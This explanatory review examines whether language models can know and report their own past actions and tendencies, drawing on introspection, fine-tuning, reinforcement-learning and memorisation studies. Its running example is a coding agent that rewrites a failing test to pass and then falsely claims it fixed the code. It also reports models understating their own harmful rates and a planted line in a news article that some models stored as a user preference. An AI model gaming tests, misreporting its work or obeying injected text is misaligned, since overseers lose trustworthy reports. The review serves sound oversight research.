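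A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence, work out what it would have said, and notice that "bread" doesn't fit. Or it could use what it computed at the time. Just before each word, the intermediate numbers in the model's layers encode a prediction of what comes next. As long as the preceding text stays the same, the software either keeps these numbers or recomputes them almost exactly, and the model can use them when it answers a later question. Removing the reasoning from an earlier turn changes the numbers for the text that follows it.

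To test whether the models use such earlier states, Lindsey altered them by adding a pattern of numbers that represents "bread" to one of the model's layers while it processed the original sentence. The visible conversation stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. In one example, it backed away from its explanation as too bizarre.

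Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had another Claude model judge how often the answers called the word an accident. Adding the matching word reduced these disavowals within a certain range of layers, most strongly a little over halfway through the model. As a control, Lindsey also added a different word, to check that the disturbance alone was not responsible. Adding the matching word only after the prefill, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect, so the reduction depended on the model's state before the word appeared.

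The paper charts the size of the drop but gives no percentages for it in the text. The drop was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many of the other Claude models showed some effect. These comparisons use the best layer and strength for each model, so they show what is possible under favourable settings. The paper's figure of about 20 per cent comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name an added concept, much as in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment.

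Lindsey concludes that some models check a reply against their earlier "intentions". The results also fit a weaker reading, in which the added numbers changed how the model understood the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when it worked the answer out again. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy the sentence accurately, but a model can do this while associating the sentence with the wrong things. On either reading, the answer depended on internal states that are not in the transcript. Lindsey also acknowledges that the experiments used only one or a few prompts each, that models never encounter this kind of interference in training, and that a pattern meant to stand for "bread" may carry other meanings too.

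For questions about an agent's conduct, the main limit is that "bread" was such an unlikely reply. The agent would find it much harder to disown a forged tool call that changes 10.13 to 10.12, because it makes that change in 30 per cent of its runs anyway. A model might also disown its own words, because the random draw occasionally produces something that the model had rated as very unlikely. An investigator who suspects that somebody has altered a transcript should compare it with a log that the software wrote as the model produced each turn.

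## Tendencies instilled by training

A fresh copy of the billing agent has the same weights, so the agent's tendency to rewrite the test in 30 per cent of its runs can affect what the copy answers, although no particular unrecorded run can. Similarly, a person may know that they are impatient in queues without remembering any particular queue.

Testing for this kind of access requires comparing two models rather than two runs of the same model. Suppose a developer trains the agent until it rewrites the test in 90 per cent of runs, then asks a fresh copy how often it changes tests. The answer carries information about the tendency if it is higher than the original model's answer, but not if it is the same, however confident it sounds.

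A model's answer about its own actions could reflect a tendency instilled by training because the model works out what it would do in such a situation, or because the training that changed its behaviour also changed how it describes itself. A model that behaves like a typical AI agent could also be right just by repeating what people have written about such agents.

### Describing a newly trained trait

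Researchers can produce such a change by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code. They then asked the models about themselves without any of the examples in the context. The models trained on risky choices could report that they were risk-seeking.

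Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that the training data showed only the choices and never stated that the model was risk-seeking, so the models could not have copied that description from it. They see two remaining explanations: the models had access to the tendency, or the training that made them take risks also taught them to call themselves risk-takers.

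In the second case, training causes the choices and the description separately, so a developer could later train the model to call itself cautious without changing its choices. Lindsey requires what he calls grounding, meaning that a model's description of a state must depend causally on that state. A model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) may be right only because training taught it to say so.

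The change that produces such a description can be very small. *LoRA* is a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a simple correction to some of the model's matrices. At rank 1, the smallest size, the correction to a matrix K is the product of one column of numbers and one row:

$$K' = K + u v^{\top}$$

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the self-descriptions. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, such an adapter has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's intermediate numbers recovered the full effect. The patterns were specific to each domain, so the experiment gives no sign that models have a general ability to look up their own tendencies.

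That result fits the second explanation well, though it doesn't rule out the first. If fine-tuning mostly adds a single push towards risk, that push could affect both the model's choices and its description of itself, without the model examining how it chooses.

Fine-tuning on narrow material can also make a model harmful in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) had such models rate themselves on six scales, including good or evil and honest or dishonest. The average self-rated misalignment was 0.04 for the base models, 0.39 for models fine-tuned on code and 0.90 for those fine-tuned on trivia. These ratings correlated strongly with the models' assessments of their own harmfulness, but both are self-reports, so the correlation is better evidence that the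 models describe themselves consistently than that they do so correctly. The large difference from the base models is more informative because it shows that the self-descriptions changed with the training.

### Reporting preferences as numbers

"Risk-seeking" is a broad label that a model could get right with very little information. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report something more detailed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.

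For each character, they drew five random scores between −100 and +100, which set how much each attribute counted for or against an option. (They call these "attribute weights", which have nothing to do with the weights of the model.) The character always took the option with the higher total:

$$\text{total}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here ω_i is the score for attribute i and o_i is how much of that attribute option o has. The models trained on 50 choices for each character and never saw the scores. The scores were random, so common sense could not help the models guess them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

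To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues gave each model 50 new choices per character and estimated the scores it was using. These correlated with the intended scores at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they then asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Its reports correlated with the scores it was using at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

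With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only 29% of the variation in the scores (0.54 squared). Training the models to report the scores for half the characters raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on the other half. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own preferences is about 0.80.

The models may still have learned these preferences as facts about Macbeth. Someone who watches a friend make 50 choices can describe the friend's taste, and the models may have learned about each character from the fine-tuning examples in a similar way. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. As with risk-seeking, the fine-tuning may simply have had the side effect of teaching the models to report the scores.

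Their third experiment comes closer to ordinary tendencies because it used 100 new characters that the models had not been fine-tuned on. When a model chose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, it relied on whatever preferences it already attributed to him. Training on the earlier characters raised the accuracy of the models' reports about the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

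The models may have got better at reporting how they decide, or a model's choice and its report may both come from a widely shared idea of what Jean Valjean would like. If so, a different model's report would predict the choice about as well. The experiment can't rule out this second explanation because it compared each model with itself before and after training.

### Predicting one's own next response

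*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had already made that comparison with a different model. The researchers fine-tuned a model on questions about its own responses to short prompts, such as what the second letter of its reply would be, or whether it would pick the option that brought more wealth. They then fine-tuned a second model to predict the first one's responses, using the same number and mix of examples, and tested both on kinds of prompts absent from the training.

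Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent when Llama predicted them. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap.

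This is evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues count a fact about a model as introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data would fail to report it. The preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' first experiment would probably not count, because anyone with Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate his preferences from them. The same goes for a trait like risk-seeking when every training example displays it.

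Binder and colleagues also tested whether the predictions would follow a change in behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On prompts where its responses had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. A general push towards some trait is a poor explanation for this, because the model was predicting details such as the second letter of its reply, which are not traits.

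Self-simulation is a better explanation. In Binder and colleagues' example, a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". Its middle layers might arrive at "Fuji" and its later layers might pick out the "u", before it writes anything. Binder and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits their finding that models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

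The advantage over another model also disappeared on a question closer to real conduct, whether the model would change an answer when the user pushed back. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5 per cent.

In the billing task, the agent changes the test only after reading the code, trying two repairs and running the tests several times. It could hardly work through all of that in the computation that produces one word. Binder and colleagues did not let their models reason in writing before they answered. An agent allowed to reason in writing might imagine the task step by step, but it would have to invent the test results.

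The models also needed training on their own responses before they could do any of this. Before that training, GPT-4o scored 32.6 per cent, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. A developer who questions an ordinary coding agent has usually not trained it this way.

### Asking about AI agents in general

In a September 2026 study, Blandfort and Pawar tested how well models predict their own conduct without it. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. The study covered six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each frontier model was tested with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

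In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers exam questions in 57 subjects, and a simulated user insists that a different answer is right. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject. They also asked the model how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations, and correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across subjects. The correlation measures how well the model predicts which subjects it gives way in more often. A model that predicts zero for every subject gets a correlation of zero, because its predictions don't distinguish between subjects.

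The table gives correlations averaged over all nine evaluations, except in the middle row, which covers eight. In that row, the last column uses Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of the model's behaviour, based on the model's record. In the other two rows, it uses the average of other models' predictions about themselves.

| Information given | The model about itself | The same question about AI agents in general | Other models |
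| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | not tested | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

More information improved the predictions. But even when shown the exact items, a model predicted its own behaviour no better than when it answered for "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' actual behaviour was a better predictor than any of these answers, at +0.53.

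The last two columns give reason to doubt that +0.24 reflects even modest self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with the behaviour of every other model. If the answers reflected self-knowledge, they should have matched the model's own behaviour best. They correlated almost as strongly with the behaviour of other models (+0.25) as with the model's own (+0.27).

It could also be that the models behave so alike that there is little for any of them to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the part of the measurable variation that is specific to a model as

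$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. For accuracy on exam questions the share is only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard. For breaking policy while using tools it is about 0.97. Those models differ a great deal in which situations lead them to break the rules, and their answers still don't reflect it.

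The tool-using evaluations are a harder test than the others, though, because the model sees only the start of a long interaction and may fail to foresee how it will go. The result is more informative on the five evaluations with short exchanges, where the model sees everything that defines the situation. Even there the result has some exceptions, since predictions from the exact items still added a small amount of information (+0.12) after allowing for the behaviour of other models, mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

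On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The margin of error runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement with size remains possible.

### Lower answers in the first person

Asking models about themselves consistently lowered the rates they gave on the six evaluations where a high rate means harm. These rates were 15 percentage points lower than the ones they gave for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower with the exact items. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they specified in advance.

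The 15 points are the difference between models' answers about themselves and their higher answers about AI agents in general. The lower answer is not always less accurate. On the reward-hacking evaluation, models understated their own rate by only 2 points on average when asked about themselves, and overstated it by 31 when asked about agents in general. On PropensityBench, which measures whether an agent under pressure uses a forbidden tool, they understated it by 42 points when asked about themselves and by 35 when asked about agents in general.

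Part of the reason may be that models answer "Would you change your answer?" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", which becomes a rate of exactly zero, but answer a question about AI agents in general with an estimate. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72 to 49 per cent.

A model's predictions about its own behaviour also depend on how the behaviour is described. When the description made clear that the model would be picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of how often it would do so fell from 75 per cent to zero. The model had the same weights under both descriptions, so its tendency can't account for the difference. It may have been hiding a rate it could estimate, or stating a principle instead of estimating. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their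 experiments can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

If a developer asks the billing agent "Would you ever change a test to make it pass?", it is likely to give the policy answer. If the developer asks how often capable coding agents do this on such tasks, the agent would probably give a higher figure that is at least as informative, though not specific to this agent.

### Training a model on its own record

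If models don't know their rates, developers could measure the rates and train the models to report them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They measured how often each model answered "yes" to various families of questions about its behaviour, then trained it to report those rates when asked. Their main measure was the rate at which a model affirmed a behaviour when "yes" was the affirming answer, minus the rate when "no" was. This difference shows how far the model leans towards "yes". Models differ much more in this tendency than in their overall answers.

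All four models became much better at predicting this measure for kinds of questions that the training had left out. But the training also changed their behaviour, because the same weights produce a model's description of itself and everything else it does. Training a model to answer "83" to a question about its own rate can move the rate away from 83. The answer then describes the model as it was before the training. Developers could measure the new version and train again, but that would change the behaviour again. The process succeeds only if it reaches a point where the behaviour still matches the model's description after further training.

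How serious this is depends on how much the behaviour changes. Gemma-4-31B's measure shifted by only 0.05, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well (0.94 and 0.95). Qwen2.5-72B's shifted by 0.12, and its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the behaviour it had trained on and at 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards. Llama-3.3-70B's shifted most, by 0.27. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama partly describes its old behaviour, but the figures they list suggest the opposite, since its predictions fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old (0.74).

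Training can also make a model's self-reports look better by making the model more like other models. After training, Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41. Predictions based on other models' behaviour, which don't use Gemma's self-reports, also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like those models. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. The gains were also narrow, with no consistent improvement on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

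Blandfort and Pawar then trained models in the same way as Binder and colleagues, using questions about single responses. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent on kinds of questions left out of the training, but its reports of how often it behaves in certain ways hardly improved, from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed much the same pattern.

They offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model processes a prompt, its intermediate numbers already contain much of what it is about to answer, so training only has to teach it to report this. A rate over many situations isn't represented anywhere in that computation, and would appear only if somebody ran the model many times. Training can add the rate as a memorised fact, but that fact doesn't extend to other behaviour or update when the behaviour changes.

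### How the two sets of results fit together

Both sets of results can be right, because they concern different abilities. Betley and colleagues asked models what kind of trait they had, while Blandfort and Pawar asked them in which situations a behaviour was more common. A model could correctly call itself sycophantic without knowing whether it is sycophantic more often in law or in chemistry.

The traits also differ in strength. Fine-tuning a model only on risky choices gives it a consistent tendency that has an ordinary name. A deployed model's tendencies come from a huge mixture of training, parts of which conflict. A coding agent may have been rewarded for passing tests, sometimes by changing them, and separately learned to say that it would never do that. This training need not make the agent's description of itself match its behaviour. This explanation is an inference from the two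 sets of experiments, which used different models, questions and measures.

Plunkett and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern neatly. Their models reported detailed numbers, not just a label, and did so moderately well even for characters they hadn't been trained on. Part of the reason may be that a preference for high ceilings is harmless, so the model has no policy to state. But harmlessness can't be the whole explanation, because in Blandfort and Pawar's study self-reports about exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, reached only +0.06. A shared idea of what the characters would like could explain the results for the new characters, but not those for Macbeth's random preferences.

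An experiment with the billing agent could test the account more directly. Researchers could train several versions that rewrite the test in 5, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of runs, without describing the behaviour in the training data. They would ask each version about its own rate and about the rate of coding agents in general, and have the other versions answer the same questions. If only the 90 per cent version gives a different answer about itself, the ability is limited to strong traits. If the versions' answers about themselves rise steadily with their true rates and their answers about other agents don't, models know more about their tendencies than Blandfort and Pawar found.

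Until someone runs such a test, a developer has more reason to heed a model's report of an unusual trait than its denial of one. In these experiments, models that called themselves risk-seeking or misaligned had usually been trained in that direction, whereas models often said they "never" did something regardless of how they behaved. But a model can also admit to a trait because of general knowledge of AI or a leading question, so the developer still has to measure the behaviour.

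### From a tendency to an event

Suppose the billing agent did know its rate exactly. A fresh copy without a log could then infer a 30 per cent chance that it changed the invoice test yesterday. The inference is sound, but the copy is estimating what happened rather than reporting it, because it would reach the same figure even if yesterday's agent had repaired the rounding code properly.

Models can confuse what they tend to do with what they did, whether they are denying an action or admitting one. "I don't change tests, so I didn't change this one" infers an event from a policy, and the policy may not even describe the agent's usual behaviour. "I often change tests, so I must have changed this one" makes the same mistake but sounds more honest. A developer who wants a confession may be less likely to question the second answer, although it would be wrong for this agent in 70 per cent of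 runs.

Even the 30 per cent figure may be wrong for yesterday's run, because the rate depends on which situations are counted. The agent might rewrite tests in 5 per cent of all coding tasks, 30 per cent of billing tasks and 80 per cent of billing tasks where two repairs have already failed. Two repairs failed yesterday, but without the log the copy has no record of that, so it can't identify 80 per cent as the relevant rate.

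Knowing the tendency becomes more useful when there is some evidence about the run itself. Suppose the developer tells the copy that the test file changed yesterday but not who changed it. If colleagues edit that file on 10 per cent of days, it will have changed in every run where the agent rewrote the test and in 10 per cent of the others. The chance that the agent rewrote it is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81$$

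A copy that wrongly believed it rewrote tests in only 2 per cent of runs would put the probability at about 17 per cent given the same evidence. The understatement that Blandfort and Pawar measured could therefore distort an agent's judgement about a particular run, even if the agent reasoned correctly from the evidence. In both calculations, the change to the file is the only evidence specific to yesterday, and the developer can check the version history to see who made it.

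## What the weights keep of particular training episodes

The proof that an unrecorded run cannot affect a fresh copy's answer assumed that nobody had trained the model on that run. If the developer does train on it, the answer may depend on what the agent did. Whether that helps anyone who asks about the run depends on what the weights keep from it.

### One update from four attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version, software scores each attempt and compares it with the rest of the group. Suppose the billing agent makes four attempts, and each scores 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't.

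| What the agent did | Tests at the end | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected the rounding code | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| Changed the expected total to 10.12 | Pass | 1 | +1 |
| Tried two repairs and gave up | Fail | 0 | −1 |
| Broke a different calculation | Fail | 0 | −1 |

The *advantage* measures how much better or worse an attempt did than the group. An online summary of *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* gives the formula, written here with g for the advantage and R for the score:

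$$g_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean score here is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. Leaving out refinements such as limits on the size of the step, the change is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i g_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})$$

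Here y is a token the model wrote in attempt i, c is all the text before it, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the edit to the test and the false report that follows it get as large a multiplier as the proper repair. This training encourages more rewrites of tests and makes the model a little more likely to claim afterwards that it fixed the code.

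The effect of an attempt also depends on the results of the other attempts. If the rewrite had been the only one to pass, its advantage would have been +1.73. If all four had passed, every advantage would have been zero, and the rewrite would not have changed the weights even though the developer had used it in training.

The formula has no term for the date or for who wrote the tokens. If a programmer had typed the same transcript and the software had given it the same score, the weights would have changed in the same way. The transcript does label the edit as the assistant's, but developers also train models on assistant turns that people or other models wrote. A date could enter the weights if the agent wrote it down, but only as part of the text, like any other word. The software adds up the changes from many tasks, and later training changes the same weights again, so the weights contain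 no separate entry for the invoice run that a later version could look up.

The score in reinforcement learning provides very little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretraining, where every token provides a signal, with reinforcement learning, where one score, often just pass or fail, may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a training library, gives a figure of roughly one bit per episode. *LoRA Without Regret*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that in reinforcement learning, training even a small set of add-on weights works as well as full training, as the company had expected from such arguments about information.

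The score adds at most one bit of information, but the update also depends on the tokens in the attempt, so training can still make the model more likely to repeat particular statements it happened to write.

### False statements in rewarded attempts

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this effect on six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They trained each model with GRPO on 3,609 trivia questions and, in a separate run, on 3,609 questions about stories and articles, with eight attempts per question. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. In their example, a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona but still earns the reward because its final answer, "Mount Everest", is correct.

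Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, picked out false statements from attempts that had reached the right answer. It turned each one into a multiple-choice question, such as where Mount Everest is, with the false statement among four options. Atmakuru and Goyal put these questions to versions of the model saved during training and calculated

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

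where M_p is the last version saved before the model trained on statement h, M_T is the final version, and a is 1 if a version chooses h and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the average recall after training on the statement minus the recall just before.

Recall rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. It rose by only 0.17 points for false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set. The increase persisted through a second pass over the training questions. The models also became less likely to reject the false statements, choosing "None of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was available.

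Retracting a statement made almost no difference to how much the models' recall of it rose. On the trivia questions, where the models often corrected themselves, the rise for retracted statements was within 0.18 points of the rise for the others in every model. A manual check found that the labels were 87 per cent accurate for retracted statements and 91 per cent accurate for the rest. Errors at that rate would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth, so a large difference is unlikely to have been missed. Retraction may make so little difference because the update formula gives the false statement and its correction the same advantage.

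If plans behave like facts in this respect, the same could happen to the billing agent. Suppose it writes "I'll change the expected total", decides this would be cheating, and fixes the code instead. Training on that successful attempt would also reinforce the abandoned plan. A later version might be more likely to describe changing the test, though the agent never did so in that run.

In ten of the twelve combinations of model and question set, however, the models became less likely to choose statements from failed attempts. Someone who remembers an afternoon's work usually remembers the failures as well as the successes, but training strengthened or weakened each statement according to the score of the attempt that contained it, which is a poor way to preserve what happened.

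The increases were also largest for the hardest questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because of how GRPO compares attempts. A single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while seven successes in eight get only +0.38 each. If that explanation is right, how well the model retains a statement depends partly on how its other attempts at the same question went.

None of this measures whether a model remembers having made a statement, because the test covers only facts such as where Mount Everest is, not who once said it was in Arizona. The comparison statements also came from the same models, so the study can't show whether training on its own words affects a model differently from training on someone else's.

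A model's recall of a statement's content is also weak evidence that training had reinforced the statement. On the questions about stories, the models chose the false statement about 74 per cent of the time before training on it and about 79 per cent afterwards. If an investigator thought a statement was equally likely to have been used in training or not, seeing the model choose it would raise the estimated probability that it had been from 50 to only about 52 per cent.

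### Training text recovered word for word

Multiple-choice answers might miss detail that a model could reproduce if it wrote freely. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models can sometimes reproduce training text exactly. Their method relies on the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, which developers usually introduce only in the later stages of training. When they prompted a model with only the opening of the chat format, it tended to write text resembling the data from those stages.

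Researchers generated 100,000 texts with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public data. The model typically wrote a question, then some reasoning and an answer. Several of the questions, including one about dividing a long polynomial, matched training questions word for word.

The match is good evidence that the question had affected the weights, especially as Barbero and colleagues also compared the trained model with the model it started from. They found that many of the training questions had become more likely, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If these figures are probabilities for whole questions, the trained model would produce such a question about once in 100,000 attempts. They could not explain the increase, which is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the model's response and, like the formula above, has no term that directly makes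 the question more likely.

The recovered question is much weaker evidence that the model remembers a training episode. The developers set the question, and the model's part was the reasoning that followed. The model may have been reproducing an old attempt or solving the problem again. Its output would look the same either way, and Barbero and colleagues could not check which it was because the public dataset contains questions and answers but no reasoning from the training runs.

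A model can also reproduce training text almost exactly but get some details wrong. OLMo 2 13B, another open model, reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question from its training data, including the correct option, 5184, but changed the other four options. For example, it turned 2356 into 2456. If a later billing agent wrote an invoice test that expected 10.31, an investigator would need the original file to tell whether the agent had swapped digits.

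The text may not come from the model's own training episodes. Developers often train one model on another's output, and Barbero and colleagues point out that this can pass on some of the first model's training data. The second model might then reproduce a question it never attempted in training.

The prompts in this experiment did not ask what the models had been trained on. The method requires control over the chat markers, which companies normally don't give users of closed models, and only someone who can search the training data can use the outputs as evidence. A developer who asks a model "Did you change the tests?" has neither that control nor the ability to search the training data.

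### Information that a question does not reach

Even if the weights contained every word of the invoice run, an ordinary question might not bring those words out. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle." The model can answer "Who did Plato teach?" without that sentence in its context, so it has learned the fact. It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when the sentence is in its context, but it generally fails when the sentence is absent.

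In one experiment, small models were trained from scratch on 20,000 invented relations and the reversals of all but 200, so they had plenty of practice at reversing relations. They recalled the relations in the trained direction and could reverse a relation that appeared in the context, but scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training.

A second test used invented codes. A model could recite a code's full definition and could encode a message when given the definition. Without the definition, it failed on messages that used symbols it had seen in the definition but never in an encoded message. Similarly, agents that learned to find objects in a maze by reinforcement learning did much worse when the goal was an object they had often passed but never had to reach.

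In each case, training taught the model to use the information for one task, but the test required another. In the invoice run, the model learns to make a particular edit after seeing a particular task, some code and two failed repairs. The question "Did you change the tests?" includes none of that context and calls for a report instead of an edit. The original task is the prompt most likely to elicit what the weights retain, and the model would probably respond by changing the test again.

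Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap in the simpler tests by putting the relevant training text back into the context. They selected the text themselves, so the models did not have to search for it, and they mixed in some irrelevant examples. This method worked much better when training had included examples of using information within a single context. Doing the same for the billing agent would mean putting the log of the training run into its context, and its answer would then be based on the log.

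In another of their tests, though, models could often answer reversed questions when they could work out the answer by association with similar items in the training data. Similarly, a model trained on risky choices can call itself risk-seeking even though no example contained that description. But all of its examples showed the same trait, whereas the invoice run is a single event. If training has linked invoice tests with changed totals, the model may say "yes" by association, but it would do so just as often about runs in which the agent left the test alone.

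### Who, when, and whether it was training

A training episode can therefore leave some of its content in the weights, occasionally including a fragment of its wording, and can make a habit stronger or weaker. These experiments do not show that a model can also tell who produced the text, when, or whether the model itself did so in training.

There is some evidence that models retain the rough order of events in their training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on facts about famous people in six successive stages, replacing each name with a random string of letters. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's intermediate activations. The classifier could tell first-stage strings from last-stage ones with over 90 per cent accuracy, including strings that were not in the classifier's own training data.

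The model could also use this information after further training. In a two-stage version of the experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer which stage a name came from, and it was right about 80 per cent of the time on names left out of that fine-tuning. They leave open whether a model could do this without such fine-tuning.

This falls well short of dating a particular training run. When every person appeared in both stages and only the questions differed, the classifier could identify the stage a specific question came from with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even that signal disappeared after further training on a mixture of both stages. The signal for names also reflected the amount of training, since names the model had trained on for longer looked more recent. All these models were small and learned from written examples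 rather than by reinforcement learning.

The same signal separated names the model had trained on from names it had never encountered, so a model might be able to tell that some material is familiar from training. But training data also includes manuals, other people's code and transcripts of other agents, so familiarity with an invoice test would not show that the model had once worked on it.

Authorship is harder still, because text from different writers can have the same format. Before the reinforcement learning on stories, Atmakuru and Goyal trained their models on reasoning written by GPT-4.1-mini, enclosed in the same tags that the models later put around their own reasoning. To show that a model remembers authorship, researchers would have to train one copy on its own attempts and another on identical text from elsewhere, then find that only the first copy claims the attempts as its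 own. The update formula gives no reason to expect that result.

Suppose a later version of the billing agent says, "During training, I changed an invoice total from 10.13 to 10.12." If the developer finds those figures in the training logs and the question didn't include them, the weights probably retain some of the training text. The developer would still need the logs to determine which model made the edit and when.

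## Actions taken by other instances, and the records that report them

Two copies of the billing agent may run at the same time, one rewriting the invoice test and the other tidying a list of postcodes. As the earlier proof showed, the second copy can learn about the rewrite only from a record in its context. Such records differ in who writes them and what they omit.

| Record | Who writes it | What it tends to omit | How an instance could check it |
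| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory file | An earlier instance, or a person | Whatever the writer thought unimportant, and often the source of a claim | Compare it with the log or the files |
| Log of tool calls | The software that runs the agent | Motives, effects hidden inside scripts, anything lost in a crash | Compare it with the version history |
| Message from another agent | That agent, or someone using its name | Whatever the sender missed or chose not to mention | Repeat the work, or verify a signature |
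| Search result | Anyone | Private details and later corrections | Compare independent sources |
| Published report in training data | Investigators, companies, journalists | Withheld material, and anything after its date | Look up the report, since the weights keep no reliable note of the source |

Most of these checks require tools. A copy that must answer immediately can only compare the records in its context with one another and with its general knowledge.

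### Notes that models write for later copies

A memory file often comes from an earlier copy of the same model, which chose what to write while it had the whole conversation in its context. The later copy receives the file without the conversation.

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested what five models save about their users. In one condition, a model helped with an ordinary task, such as organising a garage, and the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The model then wrote notes for later sessions. Three of the models recorded the remark in every episode, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 99 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 78 per cent. One of Luna's notes read, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", followed by advice to use reassuring language. The user had said roughly this, but the note left out that it was a single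 remark in one conversation, so a later instance would take it for an established trait.

A note can also be wrong about where its content came from. Cahyono had the models summarise a news article containing one planted line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the line as the user's preference in every episode. The saved preference was typically for very short answers without warnings. GLM-5.3 Flash saved the wording about warnings in 56 per cent of episodes, while Luna and Haiku never did. Gemini and DeepSeek also saved the line as the user's preference almost every time when it was planted in an email, a search result or a shared document.

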